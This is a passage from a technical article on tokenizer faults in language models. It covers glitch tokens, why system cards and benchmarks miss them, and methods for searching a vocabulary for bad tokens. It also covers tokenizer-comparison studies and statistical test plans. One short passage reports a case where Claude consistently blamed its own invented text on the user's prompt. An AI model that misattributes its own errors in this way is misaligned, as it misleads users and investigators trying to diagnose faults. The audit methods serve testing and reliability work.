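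Outside developers often can't get the token numbers. OpenAI's public API reports token counts and probabilities but not token numbers, according to Microsoft's documentation for the agent-training tool Agent-lightning. Microsoft also notes there that different software frameworks can turn identical requests into quite different tokens.

When a glitch token appears in a typed prompt, the missing token IDs are less of an obstacle, because anyone with the tokenizer can usually recompute them from the text. But an engineer has to suspect the tokens first, and may never see the conversation. After a series of faults in 2025, Anthropic explained that its privacy controls limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users haven't reported as feedback (quoted in Willison, *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*). Users who don't realize that an answer is wrong have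 no reason to report it.

Asking the model what went wrong is unreliable too, because it generates its explanation from the same tokens that caused the trouble. A model that can't read a string can't compare what it understood with what the user typed. In *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a case that probably doesn't involve a glitch token, Claude consistently attributed its own made-up text to the user's prompt. Such an explanation can send an investigator looking for an error in the user's input.

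### What developers report

The system cards that developers publish with new models are a natural place to look for tokenizer tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, is more than 190 pages long. Its contents list has entries for tests of hallucination, resistance to hidden instructions and performance in many languages, but none for glitch tokens, unusual splits or lookalike characters.

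OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) groups its tests of harmful requests, image inputs, jailbreaks and inserted instructions by the type of harm or attack. None of those groups concerns tokenization, so a customer can't use these test results to judge how well a model handles unusual strings. The two companies may still run tokenizer tests that they don't publish.

OpenAI's card does acknowledge the general problem in a note on its alignment tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI's standard safety tests had also become too easy, so it added test sets made from conversations that earlier models handled badly. It cautions that error rates on these sets don't represent ordinary traffic. A test set made from strings that models misread would also be harder than standard tests, but its error rates wouldn't represent ordinary traffic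 either.

### Does it matter if the failures are rare?

Benchmarks may miss these faults because the faults do little harm. The results on the 489 affected questions support this. Before the repair, the models answered 66.1% of them correctly, compared with about 66.4% expected from their usual accuracy on each benchmark, so the glitch tokens made almost no difference. Context usually supplies enough of the meaning. For example, a model can solve a word problem about buying apples even if it can't read the buyer's name.

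Models also recover from errors while they work. Anthropic gave this as one reason why its evaluations missed the faults of 2025, saying in the passage Willison quotes that Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". If the final answer is right, the user may have lost only a little time.

The argument is weaker when the task depends on the exact string. The repair would correct about one wrong answer per 100 benchmark-style questions containing a glitch token, but about 23 per 100 practical tasks like those in the table above. Which figure is closer to real use depends on what people ask for. Someone discussing history will seldom need an unusual string reproduced exactly, but a coding agent constantly has to copy file names and identifiers, and one wrong character can make a program fail.

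Rare faults can also be concentrated among a few users. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 may affect every request from a company whose product name is a glitch token. Random errors at the same rate would be spread over all users, and asking again would often fix them. A glitch token has the same embedding each time, so asking again in the same words may well fail too.

The low-harm view is therefore mostly right about general conversation but much less convincing for names, code and data. Benchmark averages don't show how common each kind of use is, because benchmark questions aren't sampled from what people ask.

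### When the tokenizer gets the blame for something else

Garbled output can also lead people to blame the tokenizer when it is working correctly. According to snowan's notes in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, some Claude users in August and September 2025 received English answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and code with obvious syntax errors. Some of Anthropic's servers were misconfigured and occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very unlikely. The tokenizer then correctly converted that token into text, although the stray characters might have suggested a damaged vocabulary.

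The server misconfiguration affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 from 25 to 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Two other faults overlapped with it. InfoQ (2025) reports that a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, and a compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Each fault had different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to any single cause. A tokenizer fault would not normally come and go as these did, because the vocabulary stays fixed after training.

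Repetition can also have more than one cause. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says its coding tool became forgetful and repetitive in the spring of 2026. The company had meant to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the tool delete it again at every later turn, so the model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Code reviews and automated tests missed the bug, and Anthropic's engineers took more than a week to find it.

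Ordinary tests can also miss faults that affect many requests. In the same period, Anthropic made a separate change, adding an instruction to keep the tool's answers short, and saw no decline during several weeks of internal testing. Engineers later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. So when a benchmark misses a problem, that is not evidence that tokenization caused it.

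Letter-counting errors call for the same caution. Some may occur because later stages of the model's processing favor a habitual answer, and changing the tokens would directly address only the errors caused by missing spelling information.

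## How can a vocabulary be searched for bad tokens?

Ordinary benchmarks seldom contain bad tokens, but a vocabulary is a finite list, so a developer can search all of it. The right method depends on whether the developer has the tokenizer, has the model's weights, or can only send prompts.

### With the tokenizer alone

The cheapest check is the round trip that Land and Bartolo used to find unreachable entries, which doesn't need the model at all. It flags an entry *t* unless

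T(D(t)) = t

where D decodes a token to text and T is the tokenizer. Suppose a developer added "we" to the toy vocabulary by hand, without a merge rule. The tokenizer would encode the text "we" as w, e, so the check would flag the entry as unreachable.

Land and Bartolo leave out entries that hold part of a character, because these have no text of their own to encode. In OLMo's tokenizer, the check flagged over 200 combinations of spaces and line breaks, but many of them seem to have occurred in the model's training text. They were flagged partly because a new version of the tokenizer software behaved differently from the old one. An entry that was trained may therefore be flagged because the current software splits text differently from the software used in training.

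The check can also miss bad entries. Land and Bartolo expected StableLM2's entries for longer numbers to fail, but a tokenizer configuration error hid the problem at first.

The check's main weakness is that it finds only unreachable entries. " SolidGoldMagikarp" passes because the tokenizer turns that text into that token. Leftovers such as "es" in the toy vocabulary also pass. Finding these tokens requires information about the model.

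### With the embeddings

Training leaves two signs that a vocabulary entry is unused, as described earlier. Weight decay shrinks the entry's row in the input table, and its row in the output table ends up pointing in the same direction as the rows of other unused entries. Land and Bartolo built an indicator from each sign.

The output indicator needs a reference set R of entries known to be unused. Developers often reserve some entries for later use, and the table may have more rows than the vocabulary has tokens. The 13 byte values that UTF-8 never uses also serve. The first step is to average the output rows E_i of these entries:

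u = (1/|R|) × (sum of E_i over all i in R)

The second step is to calculate how far each entry's row points away from that average:

d_i = 1 − (E_i · u) / (‖E_i‖ ‖u‖)

This is the cosine distance, which does not depend on the length of the rows. If *u* were (3, 4), a row of (6, 8) would have distance 0, because it points the same way, and a row of (4, −3) would have distance 1, because it is at right angles to *u*. Entries with smaller distances are more suspicious.

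The input indicator is the length of the entry's input row, ‖E_in,i‖, and needs no reference set. It works only if the model has separate input and output tables. In models that use a single table for both, every training step changes every row, so an unused row may not shrink. Land and Bartolo use the cosine distance for single-table models and the input length for the rest.

Both indicators rank the entries but provide no cutoff for the bad ones, so Land and Bartolo run the repetition test described earlier on the most suspicious 2%. The test uses three prompts: one imitates a device that repeats its input, another asks what the string means, and the last repeats the string over and over. An entry must fail all three to count as under-trained.

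They checked the ranking on OLMo by running the prompts on all 49,575 testable entries, and 191 failed. The shortlist of 993 entries with the shortest input rows contained 175 of these failures, or 92%. About 18% of the shortlist failed, compared with 0.4% of all the entries tested. Four other versions of the indicator found between 177 and 179 of the failures, so the exact formula hardly mattered for this model.

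A 2% shortlist is too short for some vocabularies. In Qwen1.5-32B, 83% of the shortlisted entries failed, so there were almost certainly more bad entries below the cutoff.

The length of a token's input embedding also depends on how the developer applied weight decay. The first version of OLMo applied none to its embeddings, so only the output indicator worked. In gpt-oss, a search for short embeddings would have put the spam phrases at the bottom of the list, because their embeddings are unusually long.

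### With clusters of embeddings

Li and colleagues noticed that glitch tokens tend to lie close together in the embedding space, which fits the idea that unused rows receive similar updates. Their tool, GlitchHunter, links each token to its nearest neighbours and divides the resulting network into clusters. It tests each cluster for glitch tokens and drops the clusters that seem to have none. Then it builds a new network from the remaining tokens and repeats the process until nothing changes.

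Li and colleagues report that GlitchHunter found 63.2% of the glitch tokens on average, with 73.4% fewer queries than testing every entry. It can easily miss a bad token surrounded by normal ones, because it may discard the token along with its cluster.

*GlitchProber* (2024) uses the model's internal activity instead of its embeddings. It trains a classifier on a sample of tokens labelled as normal or glitch, then applies it to the rest of the vocabulary. It reportedly takes 40% less time than earlier methods.

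### With the output layer

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, looks for groups of tokens in the output table without running the model. The method splits the table W into three parts by singular value decomposition, a standard operation on matrices:

W = U S Vᵀ

Each column of U gives every token a score along one direction, and S holds the strength of each direction. Miyashita lists the 20 highest-scoring tokens for each of the 30 strongest directions. This takes five lines of code and a few minutes on one GPU. In gpt-oss-120b, the highest-scoring tokens for one direction were words from software engineering, and for another they were all numbers.

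These groups can suggest what kinds of text strongly influenced a model, including text its developer might not want. But a string can be over-represented in training without being unreadable to the model. For example, a model may perfectly repeat a spam phrase that appeared thousands of times in its training data. Miyashita also proposes a separate score for glitch tokens, which picked out a well-known one in gpt-oss-120b, but one success isn't enough to tell how many glitch tokens the score misses or how many normal tokens it flags.

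The groups can be hard to interpret. In Gemma-2-2B, the most coherent group consists of English words spelled with the long s (ſ), which printers used before the nineteenth century. Miyashita infers that Google trained the model on a large volume of old books. However, Land and Bartolo found many long-s entries among the under-trained tokens of the first Gemma models, whose vocabulary is the same size. The output rows for unused tokens point in the same direction, so those tokens would also form a coherent group.

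The decomposition can't show whether the tokens at the top of a list are ones the model readily writes or ones it avoids, because reversing the signs of a column of U and the matching column of V leaves W unchanged. Prompting the model with those tokens, or counting them in the training text, would show which they are.

### With gradients

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, search for tokens that make the model uncertain. They ask it to repeat a token *t* and write the beginning of its reply themselves, so that the next token should be *t*. The uncertainty is the entropy of the model's prediction:

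H(t) = −[sum of p(v) × log p(v) over all tokens v in the vocabulary]

where p(v) is the probability that *v* comes next. The entropy is 0 if the model is certain, and about 6.9 if it divides its probability evenly among 1,000 tokens.

Calculating the entropy for every token would mean running the model on the whole vocabulary. GlitchMiner estimates it instead, from the gradient, which shows how the entropy changes as the embedding changes. If *c* is the current token and *e* stands for an embedding, then

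H(t) ≈ H(c) + ∇H(c) · (e_t − e_c)

The estimate is good only for tokens close to *c*, so the search moves in short steps:

1. Find the 32 nearest neighbours of the current token that the search has not yet tested.
2. Estimate their entropies and pick the eight highest.
3. Run the model on those eight, and record as glitch tokens any that it fails to repeat under three different wordings.
4. Move to the one with the highest true entropy and start again.

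Wu and colleagues compared three methods, including Land and Bartolo's embedding ranking, by counting the glitch tokens among each method's first 1,000 and first 2,000 candidates.

| Model | GlitchHunter | Embedding ranking | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 / 56 | 664 / 935 | 568 / 1,164 |
| Llama-2-7B | 61 / 126 | 100 / 186 | 319 / 532 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75 / 180 | 1,000 / 1,893 | 1,000 / 1,839 |
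| Mistral-7B | 6 / 19 | 110 / 130 | 219 / 302 |
| Average of ten models | 40.9 / 83.0 | 553.9 / 885.6 | 612.0 / 980.1 |

GlitchMiner found 10.7% more bad tokens on average than the simpler embedding ranking, but the embedding ranking found more in the first 1,000 candidates for Llama-3.1-8B. In the second 1,000, the embedding ranking found only 271, while GlitchMiner found 596. That was slightly more than GlitchMiner found in its first 1,000, so it had clearly not found all of that model's bad tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B, nearly every candidate was bad with either method, so the results are little help in deciding which method is better.

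GlitchHunter's poor results seem inconsistent with the 63.2% that Li and colleagues report. The two teams used different definitions. Li and colleagues counted a token if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or give its length, while Wu and colleagues required the model to fail three versions of the repetition task. GlitchHunter also sorts tokens into clusters, so comparing only the first 2,000 candidates may understate its performance. Even so, it would be a poor choice for finding the worst tokens quickly.

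Searching for uncertainty can miss tokens that a model gets wrong with confidence. If the model turns "bsite" into "website" with a probability near 1, the entropy is close to 0, so the search won't select that token for testing. Wu and colleagues found that glitch tokens have higher entropy than normal ones on average, but many glitch tokens could still have low entropy.

### With prompts alone

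Someone who knows the vocabulary but has no access to the weights can ask the model to repeat every entry. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) describes a search of DeepSeek's 128,000-token vocabulary that used this method. The search found " Nameeee", which the models treated sometimes as an emoji and sometimes as a mathematical expression.

GlitchQuiz, from *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, adds more kinds of question and more wordings. The census described earlier used its three tasks, which are repeating, spelling and counting. The spelling and counting tasks use bytes for any entry that can't be decoded into characters.

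Tang and colleagues say that GlitchQuiz surpasses earlier detection methods, but their abstract gives no figures. In a rough comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, the three tasks in their census flagged 22,026 entries (11,733 by repetition alone), while GlitchMiner found 1,164 in its first 2,000 candidates. Most of this 19-fold difference comes from looser criteria and more tests, rather than from better recognition of bad tokens.

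This method's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on a ranking, so it doesn't skip tokens just because their embeddings look normal. It can still pass a token that the model copies and spells correctly but doesn't connect with its meaning. For example, none of the three tasks would show that a model mistakes the name of an icon library for the name of a game.

### Cost, false positives and misses

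The table compares the methods for a vocabulary of 128,256 entries. Each prompt count is the number of entries tested multiplied by the number of prompts per entry, such as three prompts for each of the 2,565 entries in a 2% shortlist.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-trip check | Tokenizer | No model runs | Entries that training did use, under older software | Every bad token a user can type |
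| Embedding indicators | Weights | About 7,700 prompts | 82% of OLMo's shortlist, which the prompts then clear | 8% in OLMo, more if over 2% of entries are bad |
| GlitchHunter | Weights | 73% fewer queries than a full search | Few (precision up to 99.44%) | 37% on average, by its developers' count |
| Output-layer groups | Weights | Minutes on one chip | Unmeasured, but many listed tokens are healthy | Unmeasured |
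| GlitchMiner | Weights and gradients | 6,000 prompts for 2,000 candidates, plus gradients | Few, since a token must fail three wordings | Confident errors, and whatever the budget doesn't reach |
| GlitchQuiz tasks | Vocabulary and prompts | About 385,000 prompts | Many, since spelling and counting are hard | Tokens the model copies but misunderstands |

Li and colleagues wrote in 2024 that checking a whole vocabulary typically took them over a week. Tang and colleagues have since checked every entry for ten models, so it is now reasonable to expect the developer of a large model to do the same. The faster methods are still useful for checking a model during training, or for outsiders with only one GPU.

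All of these methods test vocabulary entries one at a time, so they would miss the unlikely pairs of incomplete characters that Jang and colleagues found. Each token in such a pair may behave normally next to the tokens it usually appears with.

### Closed models

OpenAI has published its tokenizer without publishing the model, and several open models use the same vocabulary as GPT-4. Land and Bartolo tested the bad entries they had found in those open models on OpenAI's models. Every model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them, and some models could then no longer distinguish the original string from their own incorrect version.

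Their prompt asks the model to reformat a short piece of Python code containing a list of "passwords" and to copy each one exactly, warning that the program will break otherwise. They found that this gives fewer false positives than simply asking the model to repeat a string. They also put a label in front of some of the strings, because models often drop a space after a quotation mark even when the token is normal.

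Anthropic had published a tokenizer for Claude 2 in its software for developers. Land and Bartolo searched it for long entries contained in even longer ones, since these are likely to be leftovers from merging. One example is "CandidateFaciNum", which is part of "iCandidateFaciNum". Some of these strings caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none affected the Claude 3 models, which apparently have a different tokenizer.

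If the vocabulary is unpublished, a tester has to guess which strings to try. Bad entries from open models are a reasonable start, since *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* reports that glitch tokens can also affect models with other tokenizers, including commercial ones. Testers used the open gpt-oss models this way for GPT-5. Errors can also be a clue to a model's origins. Mistral's "medium" model could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, which fits other evidence that Mistral derived it from Llama 2.

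A customer usually only needs to know whether the model can handle the strings their own work depends on. They can run the same copying test on their product names, database fields and code identifiers, with and without a space in front. A failure is worth knowing about whatever its cause, although it doesn't prove that the string is a single bad token. A pass applies only to that string and the version of the model tested.

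### An audit for a vocabulary of 128,256 entries

A developer can do more than an outsider, because the developer has the training text and can start before the vocabulary is final. An audit might go like this:

1. Run the round-trip check on the finished tokenizer, with the same software and settings that the product will use. Set aside control tokens and incomplete characters for separate tests. Find out why each flagged entry is unreachable before going on.
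2. Tokenize the training text and count how often each of the 128,256 entries occurs. This measures directly what outsiders have to infer from embeddings. If thousands of entries hardly ever occur, rebuild the tokenizer from text that is closer to the training text.
3. Train a small model first, as Land and Bartolo recommend, and calculate the embedding indicators. Test the 2,565 most suspicious entries with the three repetition prompts. If many of the last few hundred still fail, extend the list until failures become rare. Changing the vocabulary is still cheap at this stage.
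4. After the main training run, ask the finished model to repeat every ordinary entry. Retest the failures with two other wordings and keep only those that fail all three. At Llama-3.1-8B's failure rate, this would take about 128,000 + 2 × 11,700 = 151,400 prompts, well under half the cost of the three GlitchQuiz tasks.
5. Compare the failures with the counts from step 2. An entry that is rare in training and fails is probably under-trained. If a common entry fails, read the model's reply, because it may have refused to repeat an offensive word or corrected an apparent typo.
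6. Use the remaining failures in practical tasks, such as copying a sentence or completing code, to see which ones would affect users. Test incomplete characters here too, in pairs and inside whole words.
7. Save the list with the versions of the model and tokenizer, and repeat steps 4 to 6 after any further training. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so an entry that passed before may fail afterwards, and the other way round.

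## How can a test show that the tokenizer is to blame?

A vocabulary search can find tokens that a model mishandles, but many wrong answers don't involve such a token. To show that the tokenizer caused those, a developer needs a comparison in which only the tokenization changes. Released models don't provide one, because they differ in other ways too. Qwen 3 and Llama 3, for example, have different tokenizers, but also different architectures, training text and length of training, any of which could explain a gap between their scores. Researchers can instead train models that differ only in their tokenizers, or keep one model and change how its input is split.

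### Fourteen models with fourteen tokenizers

For *TokSuite* (ICML 2026), Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen base models with existing tokenizers, including those of GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2. Each model has about one billion parameters outside its embedding tables. All fourteen have the same architecture and settings, and training sampled the same documents in the same order for each. The training text was 40% English and 15% each Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

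The models even started from the same random values. The researchers combined the fourteen vocabularies into one list and gave each string a random embedding. Each model then took the embeddings for its own tokens, so a token shared by several models started with the same embedding in all of them.

The benchmark has 4,941 multiple-choice items. It starts from easy questions that most of the models answer correctly, such as the number of days in a week. Native speakers translated 40 general questions from English into the other four languages, and there are smaller sets on arithmetic and science. Annotators altered the questions in ways that occur in real use, such as typos, missing accents, abbreviations and text typed on a foreign keyboard. Changing "week" to "weak", for instance, made six of the fourteen models answer incorrectly.

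The main measure is the relative accuracy drop:

drop = (accuracy on the originals − accuracy on the altered versions) / accuracy on the originals

Suppose a model answers 36 of 40 original questions correctly (90%) and 27 of the 40 altered ones (67.5%). Its drop is (0.90 − 0.675) / 0.90 = 0.25, so it lost a quarter of its original score. A negative drop means that the model did better on the altered questions.

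The table shows eight of the fourteen models. The text column gives the amount each model read in training.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Text (GB) | Accuracy on originals | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 216 | 76% | 0.17 |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 259 | 100 | 80% | 0.22 |
| Comma | 64,000 | 279 | 84% | 0.22 |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 477 | 86% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 467 | 85% | 0.24 |
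| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 452 | 87% | 0.26 |
| Qwen 3 | 151,646 | 411 | 88% | 0.26 |
| Tekken (Mistral) | 130,000 | 437 | 85% | 0.27 |

TokenMonster had the smallest drop, although its vocabulary is small and comes from English text alone. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that its consistency helps. Unlike many tokenizers, it treats "hello" the same with or without a leading space.

Technical notation caused some of the worst failures. All fourteen models recognized "m^3" as a unit of volume, but only eight did when dollar signs surrounded it, as in the typesetting language LaTeX, and only two did when it also had braces.

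Noise such as typos and misplaced spaces caused an average drop of 0.15 in English and 0.21 in the other languages. For example, Llama 3.2's tokenizer splits the Turkish "gün sayısı" ("number of days") into gün + sayısı, but if the space is one letter too late ("güns ayısı"), it produces gü + ns + ay + ısı instead. The gap between English and the other languages depends partly on which tests each language received. The non-English average includes a severe Chinese test, romanized text with no spaces, where the drop was 0.53. Hitting a neighbouring key caused a drop of 0.18 in both English and Italian, 0.19 in Chinese, 0.24 in Turkish and 0.26 in Farsi.

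Making the model larger helped only a little. With the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, the average drop was 0.26 at both 300 million and one billion parameters, and 0.22 at seven billion. Most of the improvement was on noise, and the drop for English noise fell from 0.20 to 0.09. Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokenizer design affects this kind of robustness more than model size, training time or data.

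### Does tokenizer design dominate?

The researchers' own additional experiments make that conclusion doubtful. Thirteen of the fourteen average drops lie between 0.22 and 0.27. When the researchers trained the Llama 3.2 model twice more from different random starting values, the three runs had drops of 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. Chance in training can therefore shift one tokenizer's result by more than half the range of those thirteen. The published confidence intervals don't account for this variation, because the researchers computed them by resampling the questions, not by retraining the models.

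TokenMonster is outside that range, but it also had the lowest accuracy on the original questions. A relative drop of 0.17 from 76% leaves about 63%, while Tekken's drop of 0.27 from 85% leaves about 62%. These figures are rough because the two averages weight the question sets differently. The models with the smallest and largest drops therefore answered about the same share of altered questions correctly, and TokenMonster's drop was smaller mainly because its model started with lower accuracy.

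In another experiment, the researchers applied Phan and colleagues' byte-level probability method to Gemma 2, and its average relative drop in accuracy improved from 0.26 to 0.17. But the model did worse on both sets of questions. Its accuracy fell from 86% to 65% on the original questions and from roughly 64% to 54% on the altered ones. Because the relative drop can be this misleading, reports of it should include both accuracies.

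Differences in the amount of training text also complicate the comparison. Each model trained on the same number of tokens, so models whose tokenizers produce longer tokens trained on more text, with 100 GB for the byte-level model and 477 GB for the one with XGLM's tokenizer. To check whether this mattered, Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four models on identical text, which required about 170 billion tokens instead of 105 billion for the model with Comma's tokenizer.

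| Tokenizer | Drop, same number of tokens | Drop, same text |
|---|---|---|
| Comma | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

They take this as confirmation that extra text doesn't make a model more robust, and Comma's result supports that conclusion. But Comma's lead over the other three tokenizers also disappeared. With equal text, the four differ by 0.02, less than the difference between training runs with the same tokenizer.

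Released models provide the strongest evidence against the claim. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base uses the Qwen 3 tokenizer and had a drop of only 0.11, compared with 0.26 for the *TokSuite* model with that tokenizer. The two were almost equally accurate on the original questions (87% and 88%), so a low starting point can't explain the difference. Google's Gemma 2 9B had a drop of 0.13, half that of its *TokSuite* counterpart. Altıntaş and colleagues rightly warn that these models differ from theirs in size, data and training time, so nobody can tell which of those made them more robust. But the tokenizer can't be the reason, because each released model has the same one as its counterpart. For Qwen, the other differences changed the drop by 0.15, more than the 0.10 gap between the best and worst of the fourteen tokenizers.

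The byte-level model is also a useful control because it has no learned subwords for a typo to break up. Its average drop was still 0.22, close to the overall average of 0.24. Some altered questions are probably hard because the training data contained little text like them, however they are tokenized. Romanized Chinese caused a drop of 0.46 in the byte-level model and 0.60 on average. This comparison may make the byte-level approach look worse than it is, since that model was trained on the least text.

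*TokSuite* establishes that the tokenizer matters a great deal for certain alterations. For example, XGLM's normalization protects its model from styled characters that severely impair the other models. The evidence for a general effect is much weaker and covers only small base models choosing among fixed answers. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can copy a file name or write working code.

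### More tokenizers and more languages

*No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026) tested the same fourteen models on other benchmarks. The best and worst models' scores, averaged over the five languages, differed by only 4.5 percentage points, but on one benchmark about analogies, scores ranged from 36% to 82%. An average can therefore hide a large effect on one task, although a spread on one benchmark doesn't show which feature of the tokenizers caused it.

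Lopardo and colleagues also point out that the models range from 1.3 billion to 2.3 billion parameters, because a larger vocabulary needs larger embedding tables. Models with larger vocabularies tended to score better, but the relationship was statistically significant only in Italian. The XGLM, BLOOM and Gemma 2 tokenizers all have vocabularies of around 256,000 entries, yet the models that use them are spread across the ranking.

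A larger study avoids most of this problem by keeping nearly all vocabularies close to 128,000 entries. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers on text in 31 languages. They measured bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of a text. Lower is better, and because the average is per byte rather than per token, it can be compared across tokenizers.

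Meister and colleagues also retrained the models for five of the tokenizers with different random seeds, to see how much results vary by chance. In all 31 languages, scores varied more between tokenizers than between seeds, so the tokenizer has a real effect. But differences between languages account for 99.4% of all the variation in the scores, so a test that pools languages could easily miss that effect. Meister and colleagues recommend evaluating each language separately, because sixteen of the 54 tokenizers came first in at least one language.

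They also checked the effect of unequal amounts of training text. In 25 comparisons that each changed one design choice, matching the amount of text reversed only one result. This is better evidence than the four retrained *TokSuite* models that a fixed token budget seldom changes the result of a comparison. But bits per byte measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, and a model whose tokenizer scores well on this measure may still handle typos badly.

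Training whole sets of models takes a lot of compute, so it would help to predict the result from a measure of the tokenizer alone, such as its average number of tokens per word. Lopardo and colleagues compared 159 models and found no such measure that worked across tasks, languages and sets of models. Meister and colleagues combined nine measures, each calculated separately for every language, and correctly predicted 89% of the time which of two tokenizers would give the lower average bits per byte. All their models came from the same training setup, which made the task easier. Such a prediction can help a developer choose a tokenizer, but it can't show that the tokenizer caused a particular wrong answer.

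*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) describes a way to measure the effect of adding one string to a vocabulary. The last string to enter a vocabulary and the first to miss it are usually about equally common, so a sudden difference in how a model treats strings on either side of the cutoff should come from the vocabulary and not from the strings. In the toy vocabulary, the last merge was "low", with a count of 7, and the next would have been "ne", with a count of 6. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design and use it, for example, to compare students just above and below a pass mark. A real test needs many strings near the cutoff, since any one pair differs in other ways.

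### Keeping the model and changing its input

Someone who already has a model can compare its answers when the same text is split in different ways, as in the experiments described earlier. Only the split changes, so it must cause any consistent change in the answers.

Steger and colleagues did this with a very small model and the *TokSuite* questions. The model answered 37.5% correctly with the usual splits and 29.7% with random ones. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%, which means the random splits removed more than half of the model's margin over guessing. A version pretrained on random splits as well as the usual ones scored 36.2% with the usual splits and 35.4% with random ones. The random splits therefore hurt the first model mostly because it hadn't been trained on them.

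A typo changes both the spelling and the tokens, so a plain comparison of correct and misspelled text can't tell which of the two did the damage. Adding a third version can. With the toy vocabulary, a tester could use these inputs:

| Text | Tokens | Difference from the original |
|---|---|---|
| lowest | low, est | None |
| lowest | low, e, s, t | Split only |
| lowset | low, s, e, t | Split and spelling |

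If the second version causes nearly as many errors as the third, the split explains most of the harm. If only the third causes errors, the model handles the small pieces correctly and the misspelling itself is the problem. The test requires a model that accepts token numbers directly, so it generally can't be run on a closed service that accepts only text.

The matched random strings in SyntaxBench rule out length as an explanation. However, they are a weaker control than an alternative split because they differ from English words in both familiarity and number of tokens.

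### Counting only the answers that change

When a tester gives a model the same items in two versions, the informative ones are those whose result changes. An item that the model gets right both times, or wrong both times, says nothing about which version is harder. McNemar's test uses only the other items, called discordant pairs. If *b* items are right only in the first version and *c* are right only in the second, the statistic is

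χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Take an invented example in which a model answers 200 questions with the usual split and again with an alternative one:

| | Alternative split right | Alternative split wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual split right** | 152 | 18 |
| **Usual split wrong** | 5 | 25 |

Accuracy falls from 170 out of 200 (85%) to 157 out of 200 (78.5%). The 23 discordant pairs give a statistic of (|18 − 5| − 1)² / 23 = 144 / 23 = 6.3. Values above 3.84 occur less than 5% of the time when the two versions are equally hard, so this result is significant. An ordinary chi-square test, which treats the two sets of answers as coming from different questions, gives only 2.8. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because it removes the variation in difficulty between questions.

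Larni and colleagues used McNemar's test in SyntaxBench to compare a model's answers with and without thinking mode. For Qwen3.6-27B on 800 palindrome questions, their published figures imply that 55 answers were right only without thinking and 2 only with it. The statistic is (53 − 1)² / 57 = 47.4, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. They didn't use McNemar's test to compare English words with random strings, because those are separate items, not two versions of one item.

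The formula is unreliable when few answers change. An exact calculation instead treats each discordant pair as a fair coin toss. The probability that all the changes go in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)^5 = 6.3% for five changes and 3.1% for six, so a tester needs at least six changes for significance at the 5% level.

Running many tests also produces false alarms. Larni and colleagues made 197 comparisons between words and random strings, and at a 5% threshold about ten would look significant even if no real differences existed. They therefore divided the threshold by 197, a standard precaution called the Bonferroni correction.

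### A test plan for a deployed system

A company that uses a language model needs to know whether tokenization faults affect its own work. It could test for them as follows:

1. Draw a few hundred real inputs from each category that matters, such as each language, source code, product names, long numbers and text pasted from documents. Remove private information without changing the unusual strings.
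2. Make altered copies with one change each, such as a typo, a missing space, a different capital letter, a missing accent or an added invisible character. Have a fluent speaker confirm that the right answer is still the same.
3. Run every original twice and every altered copy once, with the same settings. The two runs of the originals show how many answers change by chance. Then compare one set of original answers with the altered ones using McNemar's test.
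4. Run the copying test from the previous section on the company's own file names, identifiers and customer names, and have a program compare the bytes.
5. If the system's software allows it, repeat the failures with the original text split the way the altered text was. Only this step can separate the effect of the tokens from the effect of the spelling.
6. Report the number of trials and failures for each language, category and type of change. An overall score can conceal a complete failure in one of them. In SyntaxBench, Qwen3.5-2B scored 70% on English palindrome questions, but it recognized only 43% of the real palindromes and usually just answered "no".
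7. Repeat the tests whenever the model, the tokenizer or the software that cleans the input changes.

Some categories will probably show no failures at all, which doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with such a result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

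(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

So if 100 trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3%. The same rule gives the earlier bound of 0.3% for 1,000 questions. One failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

The bound applies to each category separately. If a company spreads 1,000 trials evenly over ten categories and sees no failures, it can claim a failure rate below 0.3% for that mix, but only below 3% for any one category.

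The trials also have to be independent. Forty questions with 25 alterations each give 1,000 results, but a model that fails on one version of a question is likely to fail on others. In the worst case, the results are equivalent to only 40 independent trials, and the bound is about 7%. New questions therefore add more information than more alterations of the old ones.

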